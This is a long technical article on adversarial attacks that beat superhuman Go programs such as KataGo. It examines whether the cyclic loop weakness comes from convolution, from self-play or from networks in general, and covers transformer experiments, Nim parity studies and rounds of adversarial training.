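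The patches probably don't correspond to corners, because a convolutional network applies the same parameters at every point of the board, and much of what it learns about a loop in one corner should also apply in the others. The adversaries' loops varied in size and location, but Tseng and colleagues saw the clearest differences in the group inside the loop. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the victims' defences did not carry over smoothly from one to another.

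The example also explains failed repairs better than the original weakness. In ordinary self-play, no adversary moves from corner to corner, and if the network's copy never attacks loops, training doesn't teach the network even the first patch.

### How many kinds of loop fight there are

In a 2024 comment on LessWrong, Wu gave a reason why the list of patches might be so long. Fights over loops differ in many ways, and he listed some that are easy to put into words:

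- The loop can be of any size, with solid or loose connections.
- It may have no eye, an eye of up to three points, or a larger one, which works differently. The eye may also be of the two-headed-dragon type.
- The group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled.
- The loop may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both.
- Each group has its own number of liberties. Some of these may depend on a ko, a shape in which the players could recapture single stones forever if the rules allowed it. Others take a preparatory move to fill.
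- There may be another loop inside the first.

A rough count shows how quickly these combinations multiply. With three sizes of loop and the options above, but ignoring the number of liberties, there are

$$3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 2{,}592$$

kinds of fight. If the loop and the group inside can each have one to eight liberties, the total is 64 times larger, or about 166,000. Some combinations are impossible, and one game can pass through several. Still, even 21,000 AlphaZero training games with a vulnerable loop would be only about one game for every eight kinds.

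Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and some are difficult even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. Self-play explores these races reasonably well. But according to Wu, too little of the resulting skill carries over to loops, so the network would have to learn about loops largely from examples that self-play rarely produces. This leaves many flaws, including in positions that people find simple. An adversary finds one or two of them more or less by chance and then has little reason to look for others. Wu therefore thinks the version of the attack an adversary settles on is weak evidence about the cause.

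This account is broader than his earlier suggestion that networks count liberties twice around a loop. If a single faulty count caused every error, correcting it should help with all loops at once, but if the network has learned many partial methods, training on one kind of loop may do little for other kinds. Both could also be true of the same network. For example, it could miscount in most loop fights but handle a few familiar ones by their shape.

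### A failure of networks in general

Tseng and colleagues concluded from their transformer test that the shared weakness comes from either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. They point out that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs chosen by an attacker. Networks can therefore have serious blind spots without learning Go or playing against themselves. This makes KataGo's weakness less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the weakness involves loops.

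Better evidence comes from a KataGo failure that doesn't involve loops. In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then has to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, and the attack is only two or three moves deep.

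Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the repetition rule. The choice of version almost never affects who is winning. Similar shapes also occur fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is safe but did not learn the exception. The network may misjudge loops for the same reason, by applying a rule that nearly always works to a rare case where it fails. But KataGo combines convolution with self-play, so the gift attack cannot show that every kind of network would make this mistake.

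### Nim, where the right answer is known

Nim makes it possible to check every move a program chooses. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the right move, write the heap sizes in binary and count the 1s in each column. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
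| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

A player wins by always leaving an even number of 1s in every column. Here the eights and ones columns each have an odd number of 1s, and removing the whole heap of 9 makes both even. The opponent's next move must change a heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can then make every column even again.

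Neural networks often struggle to learn parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. In Nim, a single hidden heap can change who is winning, so seeing most of the board may give no clue about who is ahead. Part of a Go board usually gives some indication.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board was the one above, and the larger boards added heaps of 11 and 13. They used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and carries a memory forward. Its predictions of who was winning got much worse as the board grew:

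| Heaps | Possible positions | Search simulations per move | Accuracy of the value output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50%, as good as guessing |

With seven heaps, the policy output was also barely better than choosing at random. The programs still generally gained strength against their own earlier versions, but the seven-heap program stopped improving after about 420 rounds of training. Riis told Queen Mary University of London, where he works, that impressive performance alone does not prove that a system has learned the underlying principle.

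Even the five-heap program badly misjudged some positions. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap. The network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. After more than four million search simulations, the program had tried the winning move only about nine times. As with KataGo's loops, the network directed the search away from the moves that would have exposed its mistake.

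### Is the network or the training signal at fault?

To isolate the network's effect, Zhou and Riis replaced it with lookup tables for the five-heap game and kept the self-play and search the same. The tables stored a separate policy and value for each position. The policy table chose correctly about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network. The network was therefore a large part of the problem. But a table can store the right answer for all 3,840 positions, so its remaining errors must have come from rare positions or wrong training targets. The value table was no more accurate than the value network.

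They also changed the game so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best plan is now to take one counter at a time, and parity no longer matters. With the original network and training method, the program learned this within ten rounds. This rules out a general fault in their program, but it does not separate the effect of the network from that of the training signal, because a simpler rule also means fewer mistakes in self-play and so more reliable game results to learn from.

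*Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) reports a separate experiment, without a game, that trained LSTMs to recognise whether a string contained an odd number of 1s. Some of the answers were deliberately wrong, to imitate self-play in which a player wins from a lost position. For strings of length 100, the network failed to learn the rule when more than 5% of the answers were wrong. Even with correct answers, more training runs failed as the strings got longer.

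Kong and colleagues measured how often such misleading results occur in games between copies of their trained programs. In Connect Four, the player to move went on to win from 117 of 814 lost positions, or 14.4%. In Chomp, the share was 3.1% on the smaller board and 4.3% on the larger. These shares are not directly comparable with the 5% limit, which applies to a different network and task. With the same network, adding a solver's best moves as training targets improved play but did not consistently reduce the misleading results. In Connect Four, their share rose to 17.4%. Kong and colleagues say separating the causes would require varying the network and the search budget as well.

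Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, trained networks on perfect answers instead of self-play. The million examples, split between training and testing, used 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. Each example began with a board on which all columns were even, followed by a random move, and the network had to find a winning reply. A network that saw only the current board succeeded in about 8% of the test positions. One that also saw the previous board eventually succeeded in more than 99.99%.

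Seeing the previous board makes the task much easier. Suppose the heaps were 1, 3, 5 and 7, so that every column adds up to an even number when the heaps are written in binary, and the opponent reduces the 7 to 2. That changes 111 to 010, which makes the fours and ones columns odd. The reply only has to make those two columns even again, and removing the whole heap of 5 (101) does this. The network can find this move by comparing the two boards, without counting every heap.

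Misleading game results cannot explain the one-board network's failure, since it was given perfect answers. A one-board network might still succeed with more training or another design, because Riis reports only one training run for each version. He also proves that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size, but the networks in his experiments do not belong to that class. Seeing earlier boards does not help in every game. When Kong and colleagues showed their Chomp network the three most recent boards, its play got worse on one board size and stayed about the same on the other.

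The Nim experiments therefore suggest that both the network and the training signal can be at fault. A network can fail to learn parity even from perfect answers, and wrong answers can stop a network that could otherwise learn it. In self-play these problems can reinforce each other, since the network's misjudgments lead to more misleading results. But no experiment varied both the network and the training signal on the same board. The Nim experiments are also little guide to the size of each effect in Go, where KataGo judges most positions well and goes wrong in rare ones.

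### Can "both" be tested?

The claim that both convolution and self-play cause the weakness can mean that it requires the two together or that either one is enough. These readings lead to different predictions for four hypothetical Go programs, two with convolutional networks and two with transformers. One program of each type learns by self-play, and the other learns from strong human games with the same share of loop positions.

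| Explanation | Convolution, self-play | Transformer, self-play | Convolution, human games | Transformer, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution alone | Weak | Robust | Weak | Robust |
| Self-play alone | Weak | Weak | Robust | Robust |
| Both together | Weak | Robust | Robust | Robust |
| Either is enough | Weak | Weak | Weak | Robust |
| Networks in general | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

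The first two programs exist, and both are exploitable. This rules out the claim that convolution alone is to blame and the claim that both causes are necessary. The other three explanations still fit, partly because nobody has run the tests in the last two columns. Those tests would refute the claim that either cause is enough if the convolutional program trained on human games were robust, or if the transformer trained on them were exploitable.

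Real programs are not simply weak or robust, so the comparison should also measure how much each change helps. Let w be the adversary's win rate, with C or T for the network and S or H for self-play or human games. The interaction between network and training is

$$I = (w_{CS} - w_{TS}) - (w_{CH} - w_{TH})$$

If convolution adds the same number of percentage points under both kinds of training, I is zero. Suppose the four win rates, in the order of the table, are 95%, 90%, 60% and 10%. Convolution then adds only 5 points under self-play but 50 with human games, so I is −45 points. Part of this difference could arise because no win rate can exceed 100%. It would be safer to compare how much compute an adversary needs to win half its games against each program.

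The general-failure view is harder to refute because it doesn't specify which network or how much training would be enough. Tseng and colleagues allow that a much deeper transformer might solve the problem. The strongest version of the view predicts that adversaries will keep finding attacks that need little compute against any learned Go program, and that once loops are fixed, the new attacks will exploit unrelated mistakes. A single network that withstood serious adaptive attacks would refute that version. A weaker version, that networks often fail on rare exceptions, is consistent with almost any result, so it cannot establish the cause of this particular failure.

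## What happens when the network is changed

If convolution causes the cyclic weakness, a program with a different kind of network should not have it. Earlier changes to the convolutional design had made little difference. In 2023 KataGo moved from 60-block networks to an 18-block design that uses a new kind of block and plays better for the same computation per move. Tseng and colleagues report that an adversary trained against a 60-block network also worked against the 18-block ones. Both designs rely on convolution, so testing whether it is the cause required a network without it.

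### A transformer that learned only from itself

Nobody had yet built a professional-level Go program on a pure transformer, so Tseng and colleagues trained one. They used a training recipe similar to KataGo's but replaced the convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer. It learned from scratch using only games against itself, whereas earlier Go transformers had learned from games by people or by convolutional programs. A network that imitates a convolutional program may inherit its mistakes.

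Training the transformer took 563 GPU-days on Nvidia V100s, about 2.6% of the 21,681 GPU-days that Tseng and colleagues estimated for the 2022 KataGo network. Their estimate for KataGo is well above the minimum that Wang's team had given. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional program and played worse with the same computation per move. The researchers estimated that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits, whereas a KataGo network from the end of 2023 is superhuman at 64 visits.

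*Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, gives three reasons for this estimate. Games against KataGo gave the program a rating of 3877 on the scale used for professionals, comparable to the strongest of them. On the KGS Go server, it ranked among the top players and beat several KataGo bots. It also won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang (7 dan) by 12 points, then lost to Ryan Li (4 dan) and won the rematch by 4 points.

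Li won his game after the program went wrong in the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that other Go programs have also misplayed. KataGo overcame this weakness by training on hand-made positions, which the transformer's training did not include. For the rematch, Li agreed to avoid the opening. A single game proves little, but it suggests that convolutional and transformer programs can share a weakness unrelated to loops.

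### Loops against the transformer

Tseng and colleagues first tried the original cyclic adversary against the transformer without retraining it. It won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The transformer plays below top human level at that setting, but it should still never lose to an opponent that amateurs beat. The website shows four of the adversary's wins, by 86.5 to 130.5 points, and four of its losses, by 261.5 to 337.5 points. When the attack fails, the adversary loses nearly all of the board's 361 points.

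This result surprised the researchers. They had thought a transformer's different inductive bias might make it fail in different ways from a convolutional network, even if it was no more robust.

They then retrained the adversary against the transformer. The new version won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, twice the number at which the transformer had reached top human level. It still attacked loops, but it tended to build smaller groups inside them and to fill most of the board with stones.

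In one game, the adversary built its central group between moves 17 and 49. The transformer surrounded that group, and at move 248 its stones closed into a loop, which the adversary was surrounding from outside. At move 255 the transformer captured the group inside, which was the right kind of defence and how an amateur would defend. The adversary then built another group in the empty space, and the transformer did not deal with the renewed threat. By move 283 the loop could not be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

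Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. By move 56 he had set up a loosely surrounded square group to serve as the inside of the loop. He then gave his outer groups plenty of liberties, so that the program would have to detect the danger early to survive. From about move 176 he filled in the loop's liberties. After move 208 the program could no longer escape, and it eventually resigned.

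Pelrine's win helps to answer the objection that the retrained adversary may simply be the better player because it had more compute. Counting its earlier training against KataGo, the adversary had used 2,632 GPU-days, more than four times as much as its victim. Pelrine is a strong amateur, and he would not normally beat a program that plays at top professional level.

The transformer also misjudged loops on boards as small as 11 by 11. Distance across the board cannot explain this failure, because every layer of a transformer connects each point to all the others.

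### Could a transformer count liberties twice?

Wu suspected that convolutional networks pass liberty counts from stone to stone and so count a loop's liberties more than once. A transformer learns which points each stone draws on in each layer, so it could also pass counts only between neighbours, but it does not have to.

Counts would then travel one point per layer. After 16 layers, each stone on a large loop would have collected counts from 16 stones in each direction, plus its own. If every stone has one liberty, the total is

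$$1 + 2 \times 16 = 33$$

That is five too many on a loop of 28 stones. The transformer's losses are therefore equally compatible with double-counting and with a cruder rule, such as treating any large ring of stones as safe.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional architectures "are not the cause of the cyclic vulnerability". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that the vulnerability can arise without convolution. Convolution could still have made KataGo's weakness worse. The researchers also leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would solve the problem.

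### Was the transformer harder to beat?

The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, which had 4,096 visits per move, and 78% against the transformer, which had 65,536. The lower win rate does not show that the transformer was more robust, because the two programs differed in visits per move and differed greatly in strength and training.

The compute needed for the attack doesn't clearly show whether the transformer is more robust either. Training the original adversary took about 10% of the compute used to train KataGo. Retraining it against the transformer took another 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. The transformer looks much more robust by this measure, but mainly because it was trained with so little compute. In absolute terms, the retraining took less than a fifth of the compute used for the original attack, but this comparison is biased against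 the transformer because the adversary had already been trained to attack loops.

A fair comparison would need a convolutional network trained with the same recipe and the same 563 GPU-days of self-play as the transformer. The researchers could then retrain the old adversary against each program and see which one it learned to beat sooner. Without this comparison, the experiment shows that a transformer can have the weakness, but not whether it is less vulnerable than a convolutional network.

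Research on image recognition is also inconclusive. Tseng and colleagues cite several studies in which vision transformers were modestly more robust than convolutional networks to deliberately altered images, and several others that dispute this. One found transformers more vulnerable when the attacker changes only a patch of the image.

### A network that mixes convolution and attention

Ju and colleagues kept most of the convolution and added attention to it. Their network, ResTNet, alternates between blocks of two convolutional layers and transformer blocks. To find a good arrangement, they trained six-block networks by self-play on a 9 by 9 board. Each network then played 2,000 games against a set of KataGo networks, with two seconds per move:

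| Arrangement of the six blocks | Time to evaluate a position | Win rate against KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional | 3.1 ms | 54.6% |
| Six transformer | 8.1 ms | 39.9% |
| Two convolutional and one transformer, twice | 4.6 ms | 60.8% |

The pure transformer performed much worse. It takes more than twice as long to evaluate a position, so it searches less in two seconds. Ju and colleagues think it also misses local patterns that convolution detects easily. Attention may therefore be more useful in Go than Tseng and colleagues' results with a pure transformer suggest.

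For the full-sized board, Ju and colleagues compared two ten-block networks, one entirely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks. To save compute, they trained both networks for 150,000 steps on the same million human games instead of using self-play. The games were played on the Go server Tygem by players ranked 7 to 9 dan.

### Two measures of the weakness

The researchers then tested both networks on 24 games between the original cyclic adversary and KataGo, each of which contained a loop. They first measured how well the networks judged who would own the loop. For this they used an extra output that predicts the final owner of every point, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. If o<sub>i</sub> is the prediction for point i and y<sub>i</sub> is the correct answer, the mean square error over n points is

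$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(o_i - y_i)^2$$

A confident correct prediction adds 0 to the error, and a confident wrong one adds 4, the square of the difference of 2 between prediction and result. A network that always output 0, favoring neither player, would have an error of 1.

The convolutional network's error was 2.58, far worse than the error of 1 it would have had by answering 0 every time, so it must have been confidently wrong about many of the loops. The mixed network's error was 1.07, a large improvement but still no better than always answering 0. An average error near 1 can also come from a mix of good and bad judgments. If both networks were always fully confident, these errors would mean that they were wrong about 65% and 27% of the points.

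The second measure was how often each network lost to the adversary, and the results were close to those shares. Games started from the 24 positions with the loop already on the board, and the network had to detect the danger and find the moves that would save its stones. Because the adversary's play is partly random, the researchers played each position 30 times, for 720 games in total. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of them and the mixed network lost 23.91%.

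Ju and colleagues give margins of error of about three percentage points, calculated as if the 720 games were independent. But games from the same position may well have the same result. In the worst case, all 30 games from each position would, leaving only 24 independent games, and the margins would grow to about 18 points for the convolutional network and 17 for the mixed one. A gap of 46.5 points would still be too large to attribute to chance.

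The mixed network is also the better player in general, but not by nearly enough to explain how much better it does against the adversary. It won 60.9% of its games against four small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network. Its odds of winning those games were therefore about 1.3 times as high, while its odds of beating the adversary were 7.6 times as high.

The benefit extended to ladders, the diagonal chases that can run across the whole board. To test whether the networks had learned to read ladders, Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained only a small additional output to predict whether the chased stones would escape. This output can be accurate only if the rest of the network already contains the answer. It predicted 59.15% of ladders correctly with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one. Both ladders and loops require a network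 to combine information along a long chain of stones, and attention makes that easier.

This is the best evidence that architecture matters, because the networks shared their training games, number of training steps and number of blocks. It has two weaknesses. Ju and colleagues compared only one trained network of each kind, and two networks of the same design can also turn out differently. More importantly, they used an adversary that had learned to beat KataGo, and nobody retrained it against the mixed network. Without retraining, the same adversary won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer of Tseng and colleagues, which would have made that program look almost immune. After retraining, the adversary won 78%, even though the transformer searched far more.

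The two fixed tests differ somewhat. The games against the transformer started from an empty board, so the program could avoid forming a loop. Ju and colleagues' test measures only whether a network can rescue a loop that has already formed, not how easily an opponent can lure it into building one.

### A weak network that never played itself

The convolutional network in this comparison learned from games between people, so playing against copies of itself could not have taught it that loops are safe. Yet it misjudged loops badly and lost most of its games against the adversary. Self-play is therefore not necessary for this misjudgment, and the transformer's losses show that convolution is not necessary either.

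Strong players treat large loops correctly, but Wu estimates that fewer than 1,000 of the million games would have contained a vulnerable one. The network apparently learned too little from those few examples, or instead applied what it had learned from ordinary groups.

A ten-block network trained on human games is much weaker than KataGo, so it could lose some of these positions through ordinary mistakes. But the ownership error is a wrong prediction made with high confidence, and it does not depend on the network's fighting skill.

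The transformer had already ruled out that convolution alone causes the misjudgment, and that convolution and self-play are both needed to cause it. This network also rules out self-play alone. The remaining possibilities are that either one is enough, or that networks in general tend to misjudge loops when they have been trained on few of them.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to train a pure transformer on human games. Ju and colleagues' mixed network is not enough, because seven of its ten blocks are convolutional. Its remaining losses could come from those blocks or from the shortage of loops in its training games.

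The results also differ too much in method to put all four programs on one scale:

| Program | Training games | Attack | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, convolutional (2022) | Self-play | Trained against KataGo | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Pure transformer | Self-play | Retrained against the transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |
| Ten convolutional blocks | Human games | Fixed, from positions with loops | 70.44% |
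| Seven convolutional and three transformer blocks | Human games | Fixed, from positions with loops | 23.91% |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the architecture. The first and third rows, for example, differ in the source of the games, the size and strength of the network, the starting positions and the attack, so the lower figure in the third row does not mean that human games made the network safer.

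### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo moved to transformers in the summer of 2026. According to its public training log, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official version to support them, and the new networks were stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August the developers added the first transformers to the main training run and announced that self-play would soon switch to them. By November the run's strongest reliably rated network was an 11-block transformer.

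This reverses one finding of Tseng and colleagues, whose transformer was weaker than a convolutional network that used the same computation per move. The new networks may still improve, since the developers wrote in September that training problems had probably kept them weaker than they should be.

Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer only on its own games, whereas KataGo's first transformers must have learned from games played by earlier, convolutional networks, because they came out almost a month before self-play began to use them. The transformers could have picked up the earlier networks' errors as well as their skill.

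The later networks had more games by transformers to train on. KataGo's network names include the number of training examples behind them. In July, before the switch, KataGo's log listed a convolutional network with 5,935 million examples as the strongest. The leading transformer in November had 6,533 million, so about 9% of its examples were new. But KataGo trains on a window of recent data, which under the default formula would by then have held about 115 million examples. At November's rate of roughly 24 million a week, that is about five weeks of games, probably most of them by transformers.

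The new networks have also almost certainly trained on loops, because KataGo starts a small share of its self-play games from positions that contain them. The run gained about 11 million training games between July and November 2026. If 0.3% of them started from such positions, which was the last published figure, that would be about 33,000 games. If the new networks judge loops well, these games could be the reason rather than the architecture.

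There is no sign so far that anyone has tested the transformer networks for this weakness. The training log includes no test on loops and no attack by a retrained adversary. Wu called the problem unsolved in the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, but he was speaking before the switch and did not mention transformers. AI Sensei, which uses the new networks to analyse its customers' games, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no figures and does not mention loops.

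The networks' ratings cannot fill this gap because they come from more than two million games played only between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, and warn that the ratings may be slightly inflated because KataGo plays only itself. None of these networks has trained to exploit a particular victim, so a network could lead the ratings and still lose to a cyclic adversary, as the 2022 network did.

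KataGo's run could still provide the missing comparison. It has trained different networks on the same games before, as in 2022, when a 40-block network kept learning from games that a 60-block network played. If the first transformers learned from the same examples as the convolutional networks of July 2026, researchers could have both evaluate the same loops, then train a new adversary against each with equal compute. Both kinds of network would be far above human strength and would have seen the same seeded positions, so a large difference in how hard they were to attack would point to the architecture.

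## What happens when the missing positions are added to training

KataGo's training run also tests whether the network misjudges loops only because too few of them occur in its games. Wu began adding positions with loops to the training in December 2022. The original attack soon stopped working, but researchers retrained their adversaries and kept beating the networks trained on these positions.

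### Games that start with a loop

Seeded games start from a prepared position instead of an empty board, with KataGo still playing both sides. At first, 0.08% of games started from loop positions, which Tseng and colleagues say were hand-written examples of the original attack. Wu added more as online players found other kinds of loop, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo starts about 14% of its games from prepared positions of all kinds, so loop positions are a small part of the seeding.

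From the start of loop seeding to May 2024, the run produced about 1.26 billion training examples. That is roughly 25 million games, assuming about 50 examples per game, a rate inferred from totals in KataGo's public log. If between 0.08% and 0.3% of those games started with a loop, there were about 20,000 to 75,000 of them.

These games changed the network's outputs within months, though unevenly. In the online Go forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a participant tested successive networks on a set of loop positions in 2023. The policy output learned the right moves sooner than the value output learned who was winning. In one group of tests, every loop should have lived, giving its owner a winning chance above 90%, but the network's estimates varied widely, and many dropped sharply partway through training. The participant thought the network had "over-learned" that loops die.

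The network originally made the opposite error, rating doomed loops as safe. If it had learned to count a loop's liberties correctly, it would have become better at judging both doomed and safe loops at the same time. The drop suggests that training first replaced one crude rule with another, although the participant expected further training to undo it.

### New attacks on repaired networks

By May 2023, KataGo had been training with seeded loops for five months. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that the May network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games. The 2022 network had lost every such game.

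Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the May network, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still attacked loops, but they were now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further to attack KataGo's December 2023 network. They called it the continuous adversary because they kept replacing its victim with KataGo's latest release during training. It won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The original adversary's loops varied, but this one built almost the same shape inside the loop every time. The researchers suspect that seeding had left fewer ways to attack KataGo, so the adversary had to be more exact.

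In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. KataGo learned this defence faster than its first one, which had taken several hundred million training steps.

The researchers then went back to the adversary of May 2023 and retrained it against the new network. This produced the big adversary, named after its large, oblong loops. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536:

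| KataGo network | Adversary | Added attack training (GPU-days) | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before seeding | Original | 2,223 | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | Retrained original | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Big | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

The higher figures in the last row reflect a weakness to large, oblong loops that KataGo already had in December 2023, so they do not mean that it had become easier to beat. The big adversary won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, more than the continuous adversary did, although it had never trained against that network. The continuous adversary had not found this weakness, and the positions Wu added in February did not remove it.

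People could still use these attacks too. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the continuous attack. According to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, the earlier attempts failed because KataGo detected the danger in time. He succeeded by disguising his last threat against the loop as an attempt to capture a different group of stones. With the big attack, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

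Seeding therefore made some loop attacks much harder but left another fairly easy. The comparison between networks doesn't isolate the effect of seeding, because KataGo also moved from a 60-block to an 18-block network between May and December 2023. But the failures of December 2023 and May 2024 involve the same type of network, and the May failure came after Wu had added the positions that defeated the December network.

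### The gift attack needs no loop

An adversary that starts from a loop attack is likely to keep attacking loops. To look for a different attack, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered loops. After another 1,697 GPU-days, it won 91% of its games at 512 visits with the gift attack. Its total training took 6% of the compute used to train KataGo.

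*Positional adversarial training* describes one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. The adversary later placed stones inside KataGo's territory, where correct play would have captured them. KataGo first offered two stones for no reason at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. At move 263, the adversary made one eye for its doomed group at the top of the board. After that, the group would live if KataGo offered stones there again.

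KataGo made that gift at move 344, and the rule against repetition then stopped it from recapturing. The adversary used its next turn to make a second eye, which saved the whole group. At move 366 KataGo made the same mistake on the left side and lost by 10.5 points.

Explanations that apply only to loops, such as counting liberties twice, cannot account for this. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged these positions, so seeding did not cause the mistake by distracting the network with loops.

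A general tendency to miss rare exceptions would explain both weaknesses, but search more easily corrects the one that the gift attack exploits. The attack's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits, because the loss comes soon after the mistake.

Pelrine could reproduce the gift attack only against KataGo without search. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed even when he set up suitable shapes, because KataGo no longer offered the stones. Tseng and colleagues think that for the attack to work, KataGo has to search the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to find the reply. The adversary could apparently strike this balance more precisely than a person.

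Wu also added gift positions in February 2024, and the gift adversary then lost all 200 games against the May network at 512 visits. This result shows a defence only against that fixed attack. The researchers started their next adversary from one that already attacked loops, so they did not test whether a new version of the gift attack would work.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to wait for someone to find each new attack before he could add it to training. Tseng and colleagues automated this process in their nine rounds of iterated adversarial training. They started with the 2022 KataGo network, which had never trained on seeded loops, and the original adversary. In each round, the victim trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the victim.

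The victim played against the adversary in 18% of games, but these supplied only about 10% of its training examples because it did not learn from the adversary's moves. That share is still far larger than in KataGo's main run, because the researchers were more willing to give up some general strength. In preliminary tests, a share of at least 20% often weakened the program considerably, while 5% or less slowed its progress against the attack.

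Most of the compute went into finding attacks:

| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the victim used in the adversary's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
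| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games. It rarely reached 100%, even though it had played that adversary many times and these adversaries play very badly by normal standards. In the last round, the victim's win rate stayed at about 97% throughout training.

The adversaries kept finding new variants. The first tended to use a small living group inside the loop, and the second a very large one. The seventh and eighth used kos. The ninth ended up using a small diamond of stones, and won 59% of its games against the ninth victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

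The repaired network, the ninth victim, also became weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 network won 66% of its games against it with 4,096 visits each, though the ninth victim was still far above human level. Adding many more adversarial games to training could have weakened it further.

### Two attacks by newcomers

Each of the nine adversaries started from the one before it. To test the ninth victim against opponents from outside this sequence, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against it, neither of which had access to the earlier victims.

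The atari adversary started from the same early version as the gift adversary, which did not use loops, but it again learned a cyclic attack. It leaves many of its own stones in atari around a long, complicated loop. Stones in atari have only one liberty left, so the opponent can capture them on the next move.

The adversary leads the victim to include bamboo joints in the loop. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. It is normally a safe connection because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. The adversary surrounds the loop and then threatens to cut a joint. The victim connects, which fills one of the loop's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole loop on its next move. The victim could have saved itself by capturing one of the stones in atari.

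The atari adversary won 81% of its games when the victim used 512 visits per move, with less than 5% of the compute that went into the victim. The adversary used 600 visits per move, but it still won 13% of games without any search, so deeper search doesn't explain its success. When the victim used 4,096 visits, the adversary won only 4% of games, and its training had stopped making progress.

The second newcomer, the stall adversary, started from the original cyclic adversary and passes for its first few moves. It had the same limitation, winning 91% of its games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. Search therefore protects the repaired network against these two attacks much better than it protected the 2022 network against the original one. But the ninth adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512. The victim's success against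 the newcomers at high visits therefore reflects the limits of those two attacks.

### Did attacks become more expensive?

A repair could be useful without being complete if it made attacks much more expensive. Let C(σ) be the compute needed to train an adversary σ. The cheapest attack that wins at least half its games against π costs

$$R(\pi) = \min_{\sigma}\left\{C(\sigma) : \sigma \text{ wins at least half its games against } \pi\right\}$$

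Researchers cannot calculate this minimum, because they would have to try every way of training an adversary, but the compute used to train any adversary that wins at least half its games is an upper limit. Tseng and colleagues point out that R(π) cannot exceed the compute used to train π, since repeating that training would produce an equally strong opponent. An adversary that needs as much compute as its victim would therefore not be evidence of a special weakness.

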